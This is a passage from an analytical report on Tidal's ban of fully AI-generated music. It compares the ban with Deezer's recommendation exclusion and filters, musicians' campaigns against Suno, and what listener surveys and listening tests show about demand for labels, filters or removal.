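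Musicians would get almost everything they can expect from the ban if Tidal's summer royalty rule were combined with Deezer's exclusion of AI tracks from recommendations and a search filter that is on by default. AI tracks would earn nothing, and most listeners would never come across them unless they had already saved one. Both services could still delete impersonations and tracks used for fraud. Mistakes would also be easier to correct than after a deletion, because a wrongly flagged song would stay available.

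This combination would be harder to explain to the public than a ban, and less useful to a service that wants to advertise a catalogue of human music. Those are reasons for Tidal to prefer deletion, but they have little to do with how much musicians earn.

### What Deezer's results can and cannot show

Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, said in April that the company had shown it was possible to reduce AI-related fraud and payment dilution "to a minimum", according to MusicRadar's *Daily deliveries keep increasing*. Payment dilution is the money other rightsholders lose when AI tracks take a share of the royalty pool. The claim is plausible for dilution, because real listening to AI tracks accounts for less than half a per cent of streams and Deezer does not pay for the fake plays it finds.

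The claim about fraud is more doubtful. In September 2025 Deezer said AI tracks had about 0.5% of streams and that up to 70% of those streams were fake, so fake plays of AI tracks made up at most 0.35% of all streams. In the newer figures, that share is 0.85% to 2.55%. People seem to be attempting more fraud with AI tracks, even though Deezer stops paying when it catches them. Better fraud detection could account for some of the increase. Neither set of figures includes the fake plays that Deezer failed to detect, which are what cost musicians money.

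Excluding AI tracks from recommendations should do little about fraud, because bots play whatever their operators tell them to. It can reduce only listening by real people, which by the same calculation was about 0.15% of streams in September 2025 and is between 0.15% and 0.45% now. Daily deliveries of AI tracks tripled over that period. Exclusion may have kept listening from growing as fast as the supply, or few people may have wanted to hear the extra tracks.

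Deezer could test whether excluding AI tracks from recommendations reduces their plays by recommending a random sample of newly delivered ones, still labelled, and comparing their plays with those of the AI tracks it continues to exclude. Many more plays for the sample would be good evidence that this milder measure works, while hardly any more would mean that the exclusion was having little effect.

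Even that experiment would measure only what happens to AI tracks. To learn whether human musicians benefit, Deezer or Tidal would have to track the musicians, for example by counting how many new releases by little-known human artists reach 100 listeners in their first month. Neither seems to have published such data. Tidal could compare that number before and after the deletions under its ban, and Deezer could do the same over the same months. A rise on Tidal but not on Deezer would suggest that deletion helps new artists in a way that exclusion does not. The comparison should leave out December, when Christmas songs draw listeners away from new releases on both services.

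## How artists and listeners responded, and what listeners say they want

Robert Andersen predicted that Tidal's ban would "resonate with both artists and listeners alike". In the 12 days after the announcement, most of the published praise came from music writers. Musicians' organisations had said much more about AI earlier in the year. The most detailed evidence about listeners comes from two surveys that Deezer paid for before Tidal announced the ban.

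### First reactions to the ban

Houghton praised the ban the day after Tidal announced it and called the earlier tags and royalty rule "a Band-Aid on a bullet wound". Houghton also wrote that 96% of listeners ignore AI-generated tracks, but Tidal's 96% is the share of tagged tracks without recent plays.

Vernon, a small music site that already leaves AI-generated music out of its selections, called the announcement "a historic moment for music" in *TIDAL bans AI music. Who's next?* (2026). It asked Spotify, Apple Music, YouTube Music and Deezer what they were waiting for.

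Other people thought the ban was too narrow. Parrish reports that many pointed to the word "wholly", which could still allow songs made partly with AI.

Neither Giella nor Parrish quotes a musician in their early coverage, and no musicians' union, songwriters' group or independent label appears to have published a response by 6 December. This may be only because Tidal is small and had not yet deleted anyone's music under the ban.

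### What musicians had already asked for

Musicians disagreed about AI long before the ban. In June The Fader contrasted the anonymous DJs Two Shell, who treat AI as a creative tool, with the singer SZA, who considers it the opposite of creativity.

Tidal's summer policy won some support from musicians. The musician Damon Krukowski called its provisions "baseline rules that all platforms should follow" in his newsletter, dadadrummer. The policy labelled fully AI-generated music and withheld royalties from it but let most of it stay. Krukowski was endorsing this milder policy, though he may also welcome deletion, since a baseline is only a minimum.

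Musicians' representatives have mostly campaigned against AI companies' use of their work. Music Business Worldwide's *Artist representatives launch ‘Say No To Suno’ campaign* describes a 23 February open letter urging the music community to reject Suno. Its signatories included Ron Gubitz, who runs the Music Artist Coalition, and Helienne Lindvall, president of the European Composer and Songwriter Alliance. They called Suno a "brazen smash and grab" built on artists' work without permission, and said its output dilutes musicians' royalties.

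Tidal's ban does much of what the letter asked for, because Tidal attributes 94% of its tagged tracks to Suno. But it does little about either complaint, because deleting a song doesn't undo the training of the model that produced it, and Tidal had already stopped paying royalties on the tracks it tagged.

In June, 29 organisations of artists, songwriters and managers published another letter, coordinated by the European Music Managers Alliance. According to The Line of Best Fit's *Global coalition demands consent in music industry AI agreements* (2026), major labels and publishers had written to artists to say that AI licensing deals already included their work. The organisations wanted record companies to ask artists first. A ban on AI-generated recordings doesn't meet that demand, because a label can keep licensing an artist's work to Suno even if Tidal rejects the resulting songs.

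Famous musicians have made similar demands. Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026) names Billie Eilish and J Balvin among hundreds of artists who spoke up about AI in 2024. A policy brief from Duke University (2025) mentions what is probably the same protest, a letter in which more than 200 prominent musicians condemned unlicensed AI training.

### The case against Spotify and Apple Music

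The longest argument for the ban so far is *TIDAL Figured Out AI Was the Problem*, a guest article published by Hypebot on 3 December 2026 and written by Justin Ray, founder of Narracomm. Ray objects that Spotify and Apple Music still share royalties in proportion to streams, so AI-generated tracks dilute human musicians' pay, and that labelling those tracks does nothing about the incentive to upload them. He concludes that the only solution is "removal from the catalog or exclusion from the royalty pool".

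Tidal had been using the second of those remedies since July, so Ray's argument supports the summer policy as well as the ban, and gives Tidal no reason to move from one to the other. The argument also relies on two claims that are hard to reconcile. If people are rejecting AI-generated tracks by not playing them, as Ray says, those tracks take very little from the pool unless bots play them.

Ray reports that AI-generated tracks rose from less than 1% of Spotify's weekly new releases in January 2024 to 40% in early November 2025. They make up about 5.1% of Spotify's catalogue, and 93% of them have few streams or none. These figures apparently come from *An Empirical Analysis of AI Slop in Music*, a research paper that the article quotes. Tidal's own figures are similar, at 6.3% of the catalogue and 96% unplayed, which makes both sets more credible.

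One artist in Ray's account uploaded 60,000 tracks, each costing less than two cents to generate. (Ray writes "$0.02 cents", which could also mean a fiftieth of a cent.) At two cents each, the tracks would have cost $1,200. A guitarist on the forum thread *Tidal AI policy* listed Spotify's average payment as $0.00318 a stream. At that rate, the artist would recover the $1,200 after about 377,000 plays, or roughly six per track, not counting distribution fees.

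A Spotify rule makes this harder. Parrish reports that a track must reach 1,000 streams before Spotify pays royalties on it, and that Spotify says many AI-generated tracks never do. Six plays per track would earn nothing, so the artist would need about 380 tracks with 1,000 plays each. That is fewer than one in 150 of the artist's tracks, and a bot could supply the plays, so the rule weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it.

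Ray also suspects Spotify's motives. The article quotes the journalist Liz Pelly, who reported in *Harper's Magazine* in January 2025 that Spotify worked with production companies to fill playlists with music that cost it less. If Spotify paid less for AI-generated songs, it would have a similar reason to keep them. But legitimate streams of AI-generated music earn standard royalties on Spotify, and Ray doesn't give the evidence needed to support the comparison.

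One quotation in the article is unreliable. Ray quotes both Apple's Oliver Schusser and Spotify's co-chief executive Alex Norström as saying, in nearly the same words, that there is "nothing wrong" with artists using AI "even 100%". The words are probably Schusser's, from the *Billboard* interview in April.

### Fear of false accusations

Some musicians were worried about AI crackdowns before Tidal announced its ban. In October, Gouveia (2026) warned in *The AI Purge Has Begun* that the music industry's software can't tell who is human and that "real artists are getting deleted too". Gouveia was reacting to a friend's video about the distributor DistroKid. One case can't show how often this happens, but it shows that the problem can start at a distributor, before a song reaches a streaming service.

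Tidal's ban could make this more common. Houghton expects distributors to respond by rushing to add strict AI checks. If Tidal wrongly rejects a song, its maker can still release it on Spotify and Apple Music, but a distributor that rejects the song won't deliver it to any of the three services.

Ircam Amplify's chief executive, Nathalie Birocheau, wants distributors and labels to use the same detector that Tidal uses. That would give musicians an early warning, but it would make Tidal's check less useful for catching mistakes. If the detector wrongly flags an unusual synthesizer sound at the distributor, it will probably do so again at Tidal. Birocheau also said the industry needs a partner who is clear about "where the evidence is inconclusive". Musicians would benefit if distributors had a person review those inconclusive cases instead of refusing them.

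### What listeners wrote online

Most of the online comments quoted in the press are about the June rules, not the ban. iMusician's *Tidal announces new AI policy* quotes a Reddit user who called the rules a "Big W for Tidal" and was sick of AI slop while real musicians could barely get by. On the guitarists' forum, one member thought the rules were "a positive thing for real artists" but worried about how Tidal would handle appeals.

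These comments are not a representative sample of listeners. People who post about a streaming service's AI policy care more about it than most subscribers do, and many people on a guitar forum are musicians themselves.

PYMNTS reports that the June policy was partly a response to listeners who told Tidal they didn't want to be exposed to fully AI-generated music. Tidal hasn't said how many listeners it heard from. Their preference is as much a reason for a filter as for a ban.

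There is no good evidence yet that people have switched services because of the ban. Tidal does not appear to have published subscriber numbers since the announcement. Even a rise in December would be hard to attribute to the ban, because people also subscribe around Christmas. Tidal would need to ask new subscribers why they joined.

### What Deezer's surveys found

Ipsos has twice surveyed 9,000 people in eight countries for Deezer, with results published in November 2025 and November 2026. Each survey found 80% support for labels on AI-generated music.

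The 80% figures from 2025 and 2026 don't measure quite the same thing. The 2025 question was about fully AI-generated music, while in 2026 Deezer reported that 80% wanted labels on all AI music, including AI-assisted songs. *Deezer to launch AI music filter as survey finds user demand* (Terroy, 2026) applied the 2026 figure only to fully AI-generated tracks.

| View | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI music should carry a label | 80% (fully AI-generated music) | 80% (all AI music) |
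| I want to know when my service recommends fully AI-generated music (streaming users only) | 73% | 72% |
| Major charts should not include fully AI-generated songs alongside human ones | 52% | 60% |
| AI could reduce creativity in music production | 64% | 67% |
| Fully AI-generated music threatens musicians' livelihoods | 70% | 69% |

Schwarzkopp (2026), in *Deezer-Studie*, reported the new results under a headline about growing scepticism, which only some of the answers support. If both samples were random, a change of more than about 1.5 percentage points would be unlikely to be due to chance. Opposition to AI songs in the charts rose by well over that amount, and concern about creativity also rose by more than that. The other answers hardly changed.

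Deezer, which sells detection software and keeps AI-generated music out of its own charts, has a commercial interest in these answers. People also tend to agree with survey statements when agreeing requires nothing of them. Labels are especially easy to support because they take no music away and someone else has to add them. The 80% is therefore probably better evidence that few people object to labels than that most people feel strongly about them.

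Deezer would struggle to meet the wish for labels on AI-assisted music. Its chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, told Reuters that such music remains harder to detect, and Terroy reports that the search filter due in December won't cover it. Deezer would need musicians and record labels to declare how they used AI, which Apple requires and Spotify invites. Tidal's ban doesn't meet this wish either, because it leaves AI-assisted songs in the catalogue without a label.

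Many people may have AI-generated music without realising it. In the 2026 survey, 74% of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated tracks in their playlists, while Deezer says that 57% of people do have some. If both figures described the same people, at least 31% would be mistaken:

- 100% − 74% = 26% think they may have such a track.
- 57% − 26% = 31% have one but think they don't.

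But the 57% describes Deezer's new subscribers, not the people Ipsos surveyed, and detection errors probably inflate it, so the true number of mistaken listeners could be much lower.

### Labels, filters and bans

Support falls when the question is whether to avoid AI-generated music. In Deezer's 2025 survey, 45% of streaming users wanted to filter out fully AI-generated music and 40% said they would skip it. Two thirds said they would listen to it at least once out of curiosity.

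Many listeners therefore want to know when music is AI-generated but don't necessarily want to block it. If the people who answered the label question were similar to those who answered the filter question, at least 35% wanted a label but no filter.

A filter is also much milder than a ban, because it leaves other people free to listen. Some of the 45% may be happy for AI-generated music to stay on the service as long as they don't have to hear it. Most people who want the music deleted would presumably also want to filter it out, so 45% is probably a rough upper limit on support for a ban in 2025. Support may have grown since, but even if the limit rose by eight points, as opposition to AI songs in the charts did, it would be only about 53%.

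Of these results, the chart question comes closest to measuring support for a ban, but someone can think that a generated song shouldn't compete with human musicians for a chart place and still see no reason to delete it. Australia's chart rule makes the same distinction. A direct poll would have to ask people to choose between labels, a filter and deletion, and tell them that a ban might remove some human-made songs by mistake. Nobody appears to have published one.

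### Polls from outside the streaming services

A 2026 study by Luminate, which sells data to the entertainment industry, found that interest in AI music was falling. Michigan Public reports that the fall was sharpest among Gen Z and Gen Alpha, roughly the people under 30. This makes it less likely that opposition to AI music will fade as younger listeners replace older ones. But listeners who lose interest in AI music don't necessarily want it removed, and if a service waited, its subscribers might ignore the music on their own.

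The Duke brief says 79% of listeners feel that human creativity remains essential to making music. The figure probably comes from a 2023 survey by IFPI, the record companies' organisation. If so, it predates the tools that produced nearly all the tracks Tidal plans to delete. It is also compatible with almost any policy, since a person who believes in human creativity could want Tidal's ban, Apple's labels or Spotify's protection for real artists.

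### Whether people can hear the difference

In Ipsos's 2025 listening test, 97% of people failed to sort two AI-generated songs and one human song correctly. *AI-Generated Music Is Everywhere* (Sayers, 2026) carried a headline that only 3% of listeners can tell the difference, presumably referring to the people who sorted the songs correctly in the same test.

The headline reads too much into the test, because guessing should have produced a better score. Someone who tossed a coin for each song would get all three right one time in eight, or 12.5% of the time. A result of 3% suggests that people were biased towards one answer. For example, suppose listeners hear no difference at all but call 80% of songs human. Their chance of identifying one human song and two generated ones is:

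0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 3.2%

That is almost exactly what Ipsos found. Any "don't know" answers would also have counted as failures. So the test is good evidence that people rarely notice generated songs, but it doesn't measure how often a listener is right about a single song. It also used only three songs, and other songs or genres could have given a different result.

Supporters of labels and supporters of a ban can both cite this finding. If people can't hear that a song is AI-generated, they can't avoid it or choose it unless someone tells them, which is an argument for labels. But people who object to AI music for reasons other than its sound, such as its effect on musicians, may not want to check every song for a label, and a ban or a filter would save them from having to.

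### Whether a label changes what people think of a song

To test the effect of a label, Daniel Shank and colleagues played the same music to different people and told only some of them that AI had composed it (*AI Composer Bias*, 2023). People liked classical excerpts less when they believed AI had composed them, but the supposed composer made no difference to how much they liked electronic music. The team suspected that electronic music already sounded artificial enough for an AI composer to seem normal.

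That experiment was about composers, and it came before generators could produce convincing songs with vocals, so the effect may be larger or smaller for a pop song on Apple Music. It also measured ratings, while a streaming service would care more about whether people skip the song or play it again.

If the effect does carry over, an AI label would make some people enjoy a song less even though the sound hadn't changed. Some of them would regard that as a benefit, because they care who made the music. But a musician wrongly labelled as AI would lose listeners who would otherwise have liked the song, and a pianist would probably lose more of them than a techno producer.

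Tidal or Deezer could measure this more directly by hiding the badge from a random half of listeners for a few weeks and comparing how often each group skips the tagged songs. The test would briefly withhold information most people say they want, so the service would need subscribers' consent first.

### Do listeners want the music gone?

Some evidence suggests that many listeners would be glad to see AI-generated music disappear. Four in ten streaming users said they would skip it, a growing majority wants it out of the main charts, and Luminate found that interest is falling. The online comments are also mostly hostile. Tidal could reasonably add that real listening to AI-generated music is well under 1% of all streams on the services that publish figures, which suggests little demand for it.

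The evidence that listeners want to know which songs are AI-generated and choose for themselves is stronger than the evidence that they want those songs removed, mainly because it comes from questions more directly about that choice. Labels have nearly twice as much support as filters, and most streaming users were curious enough to try an AI-generated song. Low listening is weak evidence that listeners want AI-generated songs removed, since people ignore most songs on any streaming service without wanting them taken down.

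Tidal markets itself to people who care about sound quality and musicians' pay, so a ban could be popular with its subscribers even if most people in a general survey would prefer a filter. The surveys provide little evidence on this, because Tidal's subscribers can make up only a tiny part of a general sample.

Tidal already has better evidence, because its subscribers have been able to stop tagged tracks from playing since August at the latest, and the company knows how many chose to do so. It does not appear to have published the number. A high number would be good support for the ban, but a low one would be harder to interpret, because many people never open their settings and some may not have known the option existed. Tidal could allow for this by looking only at subscribers who had seen the option. Deezer will be able to make a similar count once its search filter arrives.
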